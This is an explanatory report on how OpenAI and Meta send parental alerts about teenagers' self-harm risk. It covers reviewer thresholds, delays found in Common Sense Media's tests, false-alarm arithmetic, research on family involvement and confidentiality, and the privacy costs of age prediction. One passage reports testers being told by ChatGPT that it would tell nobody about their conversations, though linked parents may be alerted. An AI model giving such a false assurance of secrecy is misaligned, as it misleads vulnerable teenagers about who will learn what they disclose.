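OpenAI could test whether a crisis makes its age prediction worse by using linked accounts, where a parent's involvement makes the teenager's age more certain. It could hide the stated age and the link from the model, run the prediction, and compare the miss rate in the weeks around a self-harm flag with the rate in ordinary weeks. It could do the same for adults whose ages Persona had verified from documents. Neither group is typical, because teenagers who accept a link have probably lied less about their age, and the system had misjudged many of the adults who verify. But the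 comparison within each group would still show whether the prediction gets worse around a crisis.

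## When does a parent get an alert?

A parent can get an alert from ChatGPT or Meta AI only after connecting their own account to the teenager's. Software then has to flag something the teenager wrote, and a human reviewer has to approve the alert. OpenAI has used this process since September 2025 and Meta since July 2026. OpenAI's reviewers look for acute distress, while Meta also alerts the parent when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Altman promised in September 2025 to try to reach the parents of any under-18 user with suicidal ideation, but neither company does this.

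### How OpenAI decides to contact a parent

According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent or guardian invites a teenager to link accounts by entering the teenager's phone number or email address, and the teenager has to accept. Teenagers can also invite a parent. One adult can link with several teenagers, but each teenager can link with only one adult at a time, so if the parents live apart, only one of them gets the alerts.

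Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. Software scans the teenager's prompts for serious self-harm concerns, and a small team of specially trained reviewers checks what it flags. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by text message, email or push notification. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepted that the company would sometimes raise a false alarm and argued that this was better than staying silent.

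The parent learns what kind of concern OpenAI detected and gets links to helplines and other support, but cannot read the conversation. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the October risk assessment, quotes an alert that testers received on an older account. The alert told the parent that OpenAI had "recently detected a prompt from your child" that might relate to suicide or self-harm. It did not give the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened an hour or a day earlier.

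Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, said in Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* that the company wanted to protect teenagers' privacy while giving parents enough information to act. Adding the time to the alert would help the parent a lot and reveal almost nothing more about the teenager.

When OpenAI launched the alerts, parents could opt out of them. A teenager can also stop them by unlinking their account, which either the teenager or the parent can do at any time. OpenAI tells the parent when a teenager unlinks, but the parent has to work out what the unlinking means.

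### Alerts about violence and eating disorders

OpenAI extended the alerts twice in the summer of 2026. In July, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) added alerts for when the company deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. Parents get these alerts only after a ban, whereas a suicidal teenager keeps the account while OpenAI contacts the parent. A teenager who writes worrying things about hurting a classmate but does not lose the account would not trigger an alert about violence.

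In August, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders, intended for moments when offline support may matter most. A parent's help could be especially useful because ChatGPT's replies about eating disorders scored far lower than its replies about self-harm in OpenAI's teen tests. But reviewers may struggle to tell signs of an eating disorder from ordinary questions about dieting, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it distinguishes them.

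### Meta alerts parents when it is unsure

Meta's alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. They began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026. They extend an older system that alerts these parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time.

Meta built a separate AI system to find conversations with its assistant that warrant an alert, using signals it developed with parents and experts. These signals include clear references to self-harm, even if they are subtle. A person reviews every conversation the system flags before Meta contacts anyone. The parent then gets the alert with expert advice on how to talk to the teenager. Meta linked the manual review to its continuing work on detection, so it may not intend to keep reviewing every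 case.

Meta alerts the parent even when the reviewer cannot tell what the teenager meant. The company admits that it will alert some parents without real cause and calls this "the right starting point". OpenAI also accepts false alarms, but its published process has reviewers look for signs of acute distress, which seems to require more evidence. A sentence such as "I can't do this any more" after a failed exam might therefore lead to an alert from Meta but not from OpenAI, although neither company has published enough examples to confirm that.

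Meta's announcement does not specify how quickly Meta aims to send an alert, whether a teenager can opt out, or whether a parent can turn off these alerts while keeping the other supervision features.

### Adults choose their own contact

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary version of the alert for adults (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, which leaves out the details of the chat. Either person can end the arrangement.

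OpenAI warns adult users before it contacts anyone about them. Its help page on parental controls describes no such warning for teenagers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that ChatGPT told testers posing as teenagers that it would not tell anybody about their conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). That assurance could be false if the teenager's account is linked to a parent's, because the parent may get an alert.

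| | OpenAI's parental alert | Meta's parental alert | OpenAI's Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Teenagers with a linked account | Teenagers under Instagram supervision | Adults who choose a contact |
| Threshold for self-harm | Signs of acute distress | Possible risk, including ambiguous intent | A serious safety concern |
| Who reviews the case | A small team with special training | A person, for every flagged conversation | A small team with special training |
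| What the recipient learns | The type of concern and where to find support | That the teenager may be at risk, with expert advice | That self-harm came up, with expert advice |
| Target time | Under an hour once the accounts are linked | None in the announcement | Review in under an hour |
| Who can end it | Parent or teenager | Not stated in the announcement | User or contact |

Trusted Contact would suit some teenagers better than a parental alert. A 17-year-old who is afraid of her father might agree to an alert that goes to an aunt, but she is too young for Trusted Contact, and teen alerts go only to a linked parent or guardian. In August 2025 OpenAI was exploring an emergency contact for teenagers, but the similar feature it later built is for adults.

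### A teenager without a linked account

The system OpenAI launched two weeks after Altman's promise is narrower than what he promised. It alerts parents about acute distress, so a teenager with passing suicidal thoughts may not trigger an alert, and it works only for teenagers with linked accounts.

Better age prediction cannot close the gap left by the second limit, because it gives OpenAI a user's age group but not a parent's name or telephone number. Even if OpenAI has correctly predicted a teenager's age, it may have no linked parent to alert when that teenager discloses a suicide plan.

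The number of teenagers this leaves out is unknown. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), Torney and Radesky listed the number of linked accounts among their open questions and warned that parental controls on social media fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The OpenAI report on teenagers' use that Chakarian mentioned would be a natural place for a count of linked accounts, but none has come to light.

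The missing number, the share of minors with linked accounts, limits how many parents OpenAI can alert. The Wall Street Journal's figure is about 100 million users under 18 a week. Suppose 0.15% of them, or 150,000, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that these minors link accounts as often as the rest. If 10% of all minors who use the chatbot have linked accounts, OpenAI could alert the parents of at most 15,000 of the 150,000, even if it detected every case. If 50% do, it could alert the parents of at most 75,000. Suicidal teenagers may well link less often than others, since a teenager who hides their distress from a parent has a reason to refuse the invitation.

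OpenAI could narrow the gap by asking for a parent's contact details whenever it places a user in the teen version. Some teenagers would refuse or give a friend's number, and OpenAI would have to check the adult's identity. But it would at least ask everyone, instead of relying on families to find a settings menu.

### Who calls the emergency services?

Altman said that if OpenAI could not reach a teenager's parents, it would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. When the alerts launched, OpenAI was still working out how and when it would do this. Its current help page on parental controls does not list calling emergency services as a step the company takes itself, though OpenAI may do so under other procedures.

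Taken literally, this plan would have OpenAI go straight to the authorities about every teenager in imminent danger who has no linked account. That is much more drastic than texting a parent, and OpenAI would also need to know where the teenager is.

Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with its assistant suggests that someone is at imminent risk of suicide. The plan covers adults and teenagers. Meta's description doesn't limit it to supervised accounts, so it could help some of the teenagers whom the parental alerts leave out. In 2025, Meta made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services around the world about posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it did not report how many of the people referred were in danger when help arrived.

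### Why a person has to check the flags

Explicit signs of suicidal intent are rare among the users a detector scans, so even an accurate detector produces many false flags. The 0.15% used above comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives an initial estimate of the share of users active in a given week whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially. It covers users of all ages, so the true figure for teenagers might be higher or lower.

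Suppose one million teenagers have linked accounts and 0.15% of them show explicit signs in a week. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of those who show signs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Both detector rates are invented.

| | Teenagers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 |
| No explicit signs | 998,500 | About 4,990 | About 993,510 |

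The detector flags about 6,340 teenagers, and only about 21% of them have shown explicit signs. If OpenAI sent an alert for every flag, almost four in five would go to the wrong families. In a footnote to its estimate, OpenAI compares this to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The share of flags that are real depends mostly on how often the detector wrongly flags the other teenagers. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 57% of flags would be real. At 1%, only 12% would be. As with age prediction, a stricter threshold would reduce wrong flags but miss more teenagers who should be flagged.

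Human review can remove false flags without losing as many real ones. Suppose reviewers approve nine in ten of the real cases and mistakenly approve one in ten of the others. Parents then get about 1,215 correct alerts and 500 false ones, so 71% of alerts are correct instead of 21%. But the reviewers also reject flags for 135 teenagers who did show explicit signs, and the detector had already missed another 150.

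Under Meta's rule on ambiguous cases, reviewers accept more false alerts in order to miss fewer teenagers in danger. Suppose they approve 98% of the real cases and 40% of the others. Parents then get about 1,323 correct alerts and 2,000 false ones. These lenient reviewers reach 108 more teenagers in danger than the stricter ones but send about 1,500 more false alerts, or about 14 for each additional teenager.

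The extra false alerts may be acceptable, because about 7% of the extra alerts are correct. That is slightly above the 5% threshold in the earlier example, where a correct alert did 20 times as much good as a false one did harm. If false alerts do more harm than that, for instance because they stop teenagers from confiding in anyone, Meta's rule triggers alerts too easily on these numbers.

The label "false" is also crude, because some of the 4,990 teenagers would have suicidal thoughts that they expressed only indirectly. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may recognise those thoughts when the software has reacted to a single phrase, or may recognise that the teenager was writing a short story. But reviewers know little about the teenager beyond the text. They also see only what the software flags, and OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across many messages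 or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation.

Reviewing 6,340 flags a week at ten minutes each would take about 1,060 hours, or 26 full-time reviewers for every million linked teenagers. Responding within an hour overnight would require more. OpenAI calls its team small, which is reassuring for privacy but could mean slower reviews if millions of teenagers link their accounts.

### How quickly do alerts arrive?

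OpenAI has committed to alerting parents within an hour, according to Tech Times UK. Common Sense Media checked this in two ways between July and September 2026, and OpenAI disputes what the results mean.

To test the alerts, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent account. They posed as four fictional teenagers aged 13 to 17, of whom one was suicidal, one self-harmed and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and each contained explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert.

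The other evidence comes from weeks of routine testing on older accounts, which produced four alerts:

| | Before ChatGPT for Teens | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on the linked account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

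Two alerts for 450 prompts is not a detection rate, because many of the prompts came from one account over several weeks, and a sensible system would not send a parent a separate message for each. The bar for alerting a parent should also be higher than the one the psychiatrists applied, which was for giving a helpline number. The three-day delay is a more serious failure, because the way the prompts were counted doesn't explain it. The later alerts were faster, but two are too few to show that OpenAI fixed the problem.

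Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year might not trigger an alert the first time they disclose a suicide plan.

OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, because it first has to confirm that the adult is the parent. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson argued that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts that sent no alerts had been linked for longer than three hours, but did not say how many.

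Those accounts are the best evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but they do not establish that history was the cause. The accounts that produced alerts had also been in use for longer and were on paid plans, while the new accounts were free. The date of the suicide alert fits poorly with history as the cause, too. The alert came on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, although Common Sense Media attributes it to an account with weeks of use.

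Testers could settle much of this by linking new accounts, waiting two days and then starting the same conversations. If alerts arrived, the delay in linking would explain most of the earlier missing alerts. If none arrived, testers could compare new accounts with ones that had months of harmless homework questions and ones with a history of distress, all on the same plan.

Whatever the cause, OpenAI failed families by not listing the three-hour wait on its help pages until after Common Sense Media had run its tests. A parent who linked accounts because they were worried about that evening would have had no reason to think the alerts were not yet working. Common Sense Media also found that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. Those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT, but they show that a faster response is possible.

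The institute that ran the tests gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors, according to the Los Angeles Times. This makes it harder to dismiss the findings as an attack by a hostile group, though it doesn't show that the tests were sound.

### No public count of alerts

There are no known figures for how many parental alerts OpenAI or Meta has sent, how many were false, or how many teenagers in danger the systems missed. Torney and Radesky had asked how quickly OpenAI's alerts go out and how often alerts are missed before their colleagues' tests came out.

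The companies could estimate the rate of false alerts fairly easily. They could ask parents a few weeks after an alert whether it was warranted, and have a second reviewer check a sample of cases without seeing the first decision. Parents may not know either, but their answers would give a rough estimate.

Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example above, nearly 994,000 teenagers are not flagged, and 150 of them showed explicit signs. A company that checked unflagged accounts at random would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 teenagers, on average, to find one miss, which would be a serious intrusion on the others. It could start with conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, where misses should be more common, but it would still overlook teenagers whose messages the detector scored as harmless.

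## Do parental alerts protect teenagers or keep them silent?

No published study appears to have measured what happens to teenagers after a chatbot company alerts their parents. When OpenAI announced its alerts, the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI installs parental controls following teen’s death* (2025) reported that there was too little long-term data to predict which protections would work. Common Sense Media's later tests checked whether alerts arrived but could not show whether they help, because the teenagers were fictional. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), Vaishnavi J, who used to run youth policy at Meta, called for independent studies that use the companies' own data.

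The closest evidence comes from phone-monitoring apps, hospitals and clinics. It suggests that most parents respond well when they learn of a danger, but that some teenagers disclose less when they expect a parent to find out.

### What parents do after an alert from a monitoring app

MMGuardian is a paid app that monitors a child's text messages, web browsing and social media and alerts a parent to signs of suicide risk. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, 2025) surveyed American parents who had just received such an alert. The analysis covered 217 parents, whose children were 14 on average. About 70% of the parents opened the alert within five minutes, and 69 of the 217 (32%) had not heard of any risk before it.

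Most of these parents reacted much as a clinician would hope. They told their children they loved them, and 76% asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Nearly half limited the time their child spent alone, and about a third made dangerous items at home harder to reach. But nearly a third restricted the child's phone, which a teenager could easily take as punishment for being unhappy.

62% of the parents said the alert had improved their relationship with the child, and almost all the others saw no change. Yet about a quarter said it had damaged their child's trust in them. Both answers can be accurate, since a parent may feel closer to a child who feels spied on. Damaged trust may be more common than this figure suggests, because Burke asked only parents, and a teenager who has stopped trusting a parent may not say so. The parents were also volunteers who already paid for monitoring, and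 three-quarters of their children had previously received mental health care.

In the same survey, 73 of the 290 parents who completed most of the questionnaire felt no concern after reading the alert, and the main analysis left them out. MMGuardian deliberately sets a low threshold, so slang or a message about somebody else can trigger an alert. The true share is probably above a quarter, because an earlier screening question should already have removed most unconcerned parents. Among the 290, about as many parents learned of a risk for the first time as felt no concern.

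Families in the main analysis had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts since subscribing. A parent who gets that many may start to ignore them. OpenAI and Meta have people check each flag before an alert goes out, which should reduce the number.

Schools that monitor pupils' accounts and laptops face a similar problem, but the consequences of a mistake can be more serious. If staff cannot reach a parent at night, they may ask the police to visit, and a police visit over a misread short story is far more intrusive than a text message. Pupils who know about the monitoring also have a reason to keep dark thoughts out of their schoolwork. Chatbot companies will add to the same risk if they contact emergency services directly, as Meta plans to do.

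### Does it help to involve the family?

An alert is useful only if the parent can do something that helps. Hospital trials test whether parents can help, but the families in them work with a trained clinician, which an alert doesn't provide.

*Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of safety planning, in which a teenager, usually with a parent, lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* (Johansson, Wilbe Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 randomised trials, most of them of longer treatments. *Preventing suicide with Safe Alternatives for Teens and Youths (SAFETY)*, a small Swedish trial, compared 12 weeks of family-based cognitive behavioural treatment with supportive therapy.

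*Changes in Firearm and Medication Storage Practices in Homes of Youths* (Miller, Salhi and colleagues, 2020) examined counselling for parents on storing medicines and firearms safely at home. Four hospitals introduced the counselling in stages, so the researchers could compare families who visited before and after it began.

| Help for the family | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning, usually with parents (Albaum and colleagues) | Five studies of 36 to 250 young people | No clear reduction in suicidal ideation, attempts or returns to hospital |
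| Systemic family therapy (Johansson and colleagues) | 832 in one trial | Little or no difference in self-harm; 36% lower odds of suicidal ideation |
| Dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for handling intense emotions and included the family (Johansson and colleagues) | 283 in three trials | Share who self-harmed 12 percentage points lower |
| Family-based cognitive behavioural treatment (the Swedish trial) | 30 | Attempts by 14%, against 27% with supportive therapy |
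| Counselling on safe storage (Miller and colleagues) | 575 parents and other caregivers | Twice the odds of improved medicine storage; no clear effect on firearms after adjustment for time |

These results do not show that involving a family prevents suicide attempts, but most of the studies were too small to rule it out. For safety planning, the confidence interval for attempts runs from an 88% reduction to an almost ninefold increase. The Swedish percentages represent two teenagers in one group and four in the other. Some of the comparison groups received parts of a safety plan, which would hide some of the plan's benefit.

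The evidence that hospital programmes get young people into further care is more consistent than the evidence that they reduce suicide attempts. *Interventions for self-harm and suicidality in paediatric emergency departments*, an overview of earlier reviews, found three that reported better links to outpatient treatment and three that reported no reduction in attempts or related outcomes. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* describes a trial of family-based crisis care in which family functioning was about half a standard deviation better than with usual care, but suicidal ideation was almost the same.

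A parental alert offers much less than any of these programmes, because the parent gets only a short message and some links, with no clinician present. A realistic hope is that it brings some teenagers into care sooner and makes their homes safer for a few dangerous nights.

Supporters of alerts reply that parents cannot act on a danger they don't know about. Larry Magid, head of the online safety group ConnectSafely, argued in Meta's announcement that teenagers have a right to privacy but that "parents need to be informed if their teen may be at risk". In several studies cited by Burke, 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told a parent.

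The hospital trials mostly compare one kind of help with another for teenagers whose crisis is already known. They don't answer this argument because they don't compare parents who know with parents who don't. An alert could matter more than the trials suggest for a parent who doesn't know anything is wrong. For the two-thirds of parents in Burke's study who already knew of a risk, it could mainly add information about timing.

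### Do teenagers say less when a parent may find out?

The best experiment on confidentiality is almost 30 years old. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) randomly assigned 562 students at three California high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one recording, promised it with exceptions in another, and did not mention it in the third. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

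| What the doctor promised | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Nothing | 53% |

Students were also more willing to disclose sensitive information, including about mental health, if they heard either promise: 46.5% against 39%.

Mentioning exceptions therefore put some students off, compared with a promise of total secrecy. But a company that sends parental alerts cannot honestly promise total secrecy. It can either explain the exceptions or stay quiet about them, and here the students who heard about exceptions were more willing to return than those who heard nothing. By a simple calculation, that nine-point difference narrowly misses statistical significance, but it still does not support keeping quiet about alerts so that teenagers go on talking.

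A survey of girls at sexual health clinics suggests a much stronger deterrent. In *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002), Reddy and colleagues asked girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin how they would react if the clinic had to tell their parents about prescribed contraceptives. According to a summary of the 950 questionnaires by the Feminist Majority Foundation, an advocacy group, 59% of the girls said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections.

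That 59% includes both girls who would never return to the clinic and girls who would put off a test. A later national survey of 1,526 girls, reported by MDedge, found a milder reaction. Most said they would keep using the clinic or use nonprescription contraceptives. About 60% said their parents already knew they went there.

The clinic surveys probably overstate how many teenagers a chatbot alert would silence. The rule in Wisconsin's survey would have notified parents of an ordinary request for contraceptives, whereas a chatbot alert requires signs of danger. But teenagers cannot know exactly where a company draws that line, so the cautious ones may avoid the whole subject. Saying nothing to a chatbot is also easier than giving up contraception. All three studies recorded what teenagers said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

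King and colleagues (2012) told some young people, before they answered questions about their suicide risk, that a staff member would follow up in person. The researchers expected this group to disclose less. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* gives the difference in reported suicidal ideation between the groups as only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But many teenagers would worry less about talking to a staff member than about an alert to their parents, so the result may not apply to parental alerts.

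How much it matters that alerts deter some teenagers from confiding in the chatbot depends on how well the alerts work. Let *S* be the value that a teenager in danger gets from confiding, and *B* the extra value if a parent finds out. If a share *d* of these teenagers stop confiding because of alerts, and a share *r* of the rest have a parent who gets one, the alerts do more good than harm when (1 − *d*) × *r* × *B* is greater than *d* × *S*.

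In the Californian experiment, about 14% fewer students were willing to return when the doctor mentioned exceptions to secrecy than when the doctor promised complete secrecy. If 14% of teenagers stopped confiding and half of the remaining teenagers' parents got an alert, *B* would need to be only a third of *S*. If 5% of those parents got an alert, *B* would need to be more than three times *S*. If 59% of teenagers stopped confiding, *B* would need to be almost three times *S* even if half of the remaining teenagers' parents got an alert.

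An unreliable alert system can be worse than none. Teenagers who believe their parents will be alerted may stop confiding whether or not the alerts work, but parents can act only on alerts they receive. The missing alerts in Common Sense Media's tests are therefore a problem beyond the individual emergencies that parents could miss.

### When the danger is at home

The average parent in Burke's survey is a poor guide to what an abusive parent would do. If a 15-year-old writes about suicide because her father hits her, he could learn from an alert that she has been talking about her life at home. *Positive Relationships with Adults and Resilience to Suicide Attempt*, a study of Hispanic teenagers in New Mexico, found that those with supportive parents were less likely to attempt suicide. It also cites earlier research in which conflict with parents was a risk factor. These are correlations,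 but they suggest that an alert could help in some families and do harm in others.

*A rapid review of emergency department interventions for children and young people* recommends family-based crisis care but acknowledges that some young people have difficult family relationships or no contact with a parent or guardian.

OpenAI's rule that teenagers must agree to a linked account gives them some protection, but it fails when a controlling parent insists on the link, or when a teenager who agreed at 13 has a violent stepfather at 15. Meta's announcement mentions no exception for a teenager whose parent is the source of the danger. The reviewer may be the only person who can notice that danger, for example when a teenager writes that things will get worse if Dad finds out. Withholding the alert would then be sensible, but the teenager would still be at risk of suicide, so the reviewer also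 needs someone else to contact, such as a child protection service.

An alert can also pressure teenagers to reveal their sexuality or gender identity to their parents. Suppose a boy has suicidal thoughts related to being gay, and his parents don't know he is gay. OpenAI's alert would not reveal this, because it gives only the type of concern and not the transcript. But most parents will first want to know why he feels this way, and he would then have to lie, refuse to answer or come out in the middle of a crisis.

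Such teenagers may be more than a small minority of those who trigger alerts. The parents in Burke's survey described 13% of the children as transgender or gender diverse, and only just over half as heterosexual. But the survey relied on parents' descriptions, so it provides very little information about children who were hiding their identity from their parents.

Teenagers who cannot safely involve a parent depend more on what the chatbot tells them about other help. According to Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, Common Sense Media compared ChatGPT's replies to 201 prompts that clinicians thought called for crisis resources, before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that referred the teenager to a particular kind of medical or mental health professional fell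 from 68% to 58%.

### How clinicians and crisis lines decide

Clinicians sometimes tell a parent about a teenager's suicidal thoughts against the teenager's wishes. Good practice is to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, keep ordinary matters private, and break a confidence when there is a serious risk of harm. When it is safe, the clinician tells the teenager first and discusses how to tell the parent. In the United States, state law affects how much discretion a doctor has.

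Crisis lines usually work with the caller for as long as they can. A counsellor asks about immediate danger, looks for steps the caller will accept and may suggest someone who could stay with them. Crisis lines generally send emergency services without the caller's consent only when the danger is imminent and the caller cannot or will not accept other help.

OpenAI's threshold of acute distress resembles the crisis lines' rule, while Meta goes further and is willing to alert parents when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. A clinician can ask another question about an ambiguous remark, but a company's reviewer has only the conversation and must choose between risking a false alarm and staying silent. The chatbot could give the reviewer more information by first asking the teenager about immediate danger and whether home is safe.

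Experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) thought explicit self-harm or suicidal ideation justified telling a parent, but sadness or loneliness did not. They worried that constant oversight would destroy the openness that makes a chatbot useful to some teenagers. Many parents in the study also wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying, and some imagined having access to the chat logs.

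The experts' threshold would include some suicidal teenagers who are not in acute distress, so OpenAI's may be too high by their standard. The parents' list goes well beyond what the evidence on suicide supports. Adopting it would also make the chatbot more like the clinics in Reddy's survey, where an ordinary private matter was enough to involve a parent.

### Warning the teenager, limiting the message and offering another adult

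The confidentiality experiment supports telling teenagers about alerts in advance. When a parent and teenager link their accounts, the company could explain in a few sentences what may trigger an alert, who will receive it and what it will say. If the teenager asks later, ChatGPT should give the same explanation instead of the promise of secrecy that Common Sense Media's testers reported.

It is harder to decide whether to warn the teenager just before an alert goes out. A warning gives them a chance to speak to the parent first, and OpenAI already warns adults who use Trusted Contact. But a teenager in immediate danger might leave the house or harm themselves sooner. A company could give the warning by default and let reviewers skip it when they believe the danger is immediate.

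A limited alert can still give parents much of what they want. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, one parent suggested showing how often a worrying behaviour recurs, and another wanted a risk level with advice on how to raise the subject. A parent who knows that the reviewer considered the conversation serious can stay close to the teenager without knowing what it was about. Quoting the conversation would give the parent more context, but it could also expose an identity, a relationship or an accusation of abuse.

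The hospital studies suggest the alert should come with practical help. In a trial described in *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, caregivers who received a free gun lock with their counselling were more likely to report safe storage a week later than those who received only counselling. *Interventions for self-harm and suicidality in paediatric emergency departments* reports that families engaged best when staff contacted them again within seven days. A company could send a second message a few days after the alert to ask whether the family has found care and offer local options if it has not.

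The most useful change for teenagers with unsafe homes would be to let them choose who receives the alerts, as adults already can through Trusted Contact. A company could let them name a relative or school counsellor without a parent's approval, as long as it checked that the person was a suitable adult and had agreed. That person might be unable to consent to treatment or stay overnight with the teenager, so a parent would still be the better recipient in most families.

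Meta could test whether alerts silence teenagers because it introduced them in four countries before a planned worldwide release. It could compare how often supervised teenagers mention self-harm before and after the alerts begin, using countries that don't have alerts yet as a control. If mentions fell, teenagers might be recovering or hiding their thoughts, so Meta would also need to ask them anonymously whether they had held anything back.

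## What privacy do teenagers and adults give up?

Under a split policy, users give up privacy in three ways. The company infers the age of nearly everyone who hasn't verified it, based on how they use the chatbot. It also collects selfies or identity documents, mainly from adults it has mistaken for teenagers. Its software scans everyone's conversations for signs of danger and flags the worrying ones for staff to read.

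Altman conceded in September 2025 that asking for ID was "a privacy compromise for adults" and judged it worthwhile. But this request affects far fewer people than age prediction does, and a passport reveals less about someone than a conversation about suicide. For ChatGPT, the three costs look like this:

| | Age prediction | Selfie or document | Scanning and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company collects | Stated age, account history, hours of use and general topics | A live selfie, an identity document or both | The text of conversations |
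| Who holds it | OpenAI | Persona | OpenAI |
| How long | No fixed period in OpenAI's privacy policies | Up to seven days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons |
| What the user can do | Object by email, or verify their age | Usually decline and stay in the teen version | Unlink a parent's account to stop alerts, but not the scanning |

### Guessing age from ordinary use

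OpenAI already holds most of the data that age prediction needs, so users lose privacy mainly through what the company infers from it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) groups age estimation with billing records, police requests and parental alerts, and gives a single list of the data OpenAI may process for the whole group. The list includes conversation content, location and device information, but users can't tell which of these the age model uses.

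Users can email OpenAI to object to having their age predicted. In Europe they have a legal right to object when a company relies on its "legitimate interests", one of the grounds OpenAI cites, although the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. Users with eligible accounts can also end the predictions by showing their face or passport to Persona, another company that verifies age.

Health data is the most sensitive information involved. European law gives it extra protection, and teenagers supply it when they ask about antidepressants or self-harm. OpenAI describes the topics its age model uses only as "general". OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. Taken literally, that should keep conversations about mental health out of the age model. It is harder to reconcile with the self-harm detector, which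 estimates a health risk from what users write. OpenAI could answer that the detector exists to protect users, not profile them. But if the company stores the detector's flags, anyone who later obtained them would learn just as much about the users.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, said in February 2025 that age checks should not give companies extra ways to profile or track people. The main argument for age prediction is that it spares most adults from showing a document, which is a real benefit.

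Meta's methods have drawn a similar objection. Nina Kolleck, a professor at Potsdam University, told DW that Meta would have to build "extensive" data profiles before it could find and remove users under 13. DW also reported that Meta's AI would check posts for clues such as mentions of school grades, and photos for height and bone structure. On 31 July 2026 Meta corrected its announcement, *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*, to clarify that the AI does not use biometric data for this purpose. Both accounts can be accurate, because privacy laws often define biometric data as data that can identify a particular person, and software can judge whether someone looks young without identifying them.

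Meta's age checks can also affect people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. Under an agreement described by Fortune (2026), when Meta removes a child under 13 from one of its platforms, it will check the ages of the child's friends too.

The companies also differ in how they handle teenagers' data. OpenAI shows no ads in the teen version, so an adult on a free plan who is wrongly placed there gains a little privacy. Terms.Law, a legal information site, interprets Character.AI's policy to mean that teenagers' data is treated the same as adults' for training, advertising and retention, unless regional law adds protection.

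### What Persona gets and what OpenAI gets

An adult who verifies with a document can cover its number before uploading it, but the name, date of birth and photo must be visible. OpenAI never receives the selfie or the document, only a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona. This partly answers the objection in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* that identity and face checks give the chatbot company a lot of sensitive information. Still, OpenAI could manage with less than a date of birth, since confirmation that a user is an adult is enough to move them out of the teen version.

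Most users can refuse to verify their age and keep using ChatGPT with the teen restrictions. Users in Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document, have had less choice. In early 2026, according to PC Gamer, OpenAI gave them 60 days to verify after a prompt before it disabled certain features. On its current help page, OpenAI no longer mentions the 60 days, but it tells anyone who gets a notice of required verification to meet the deadline shown.

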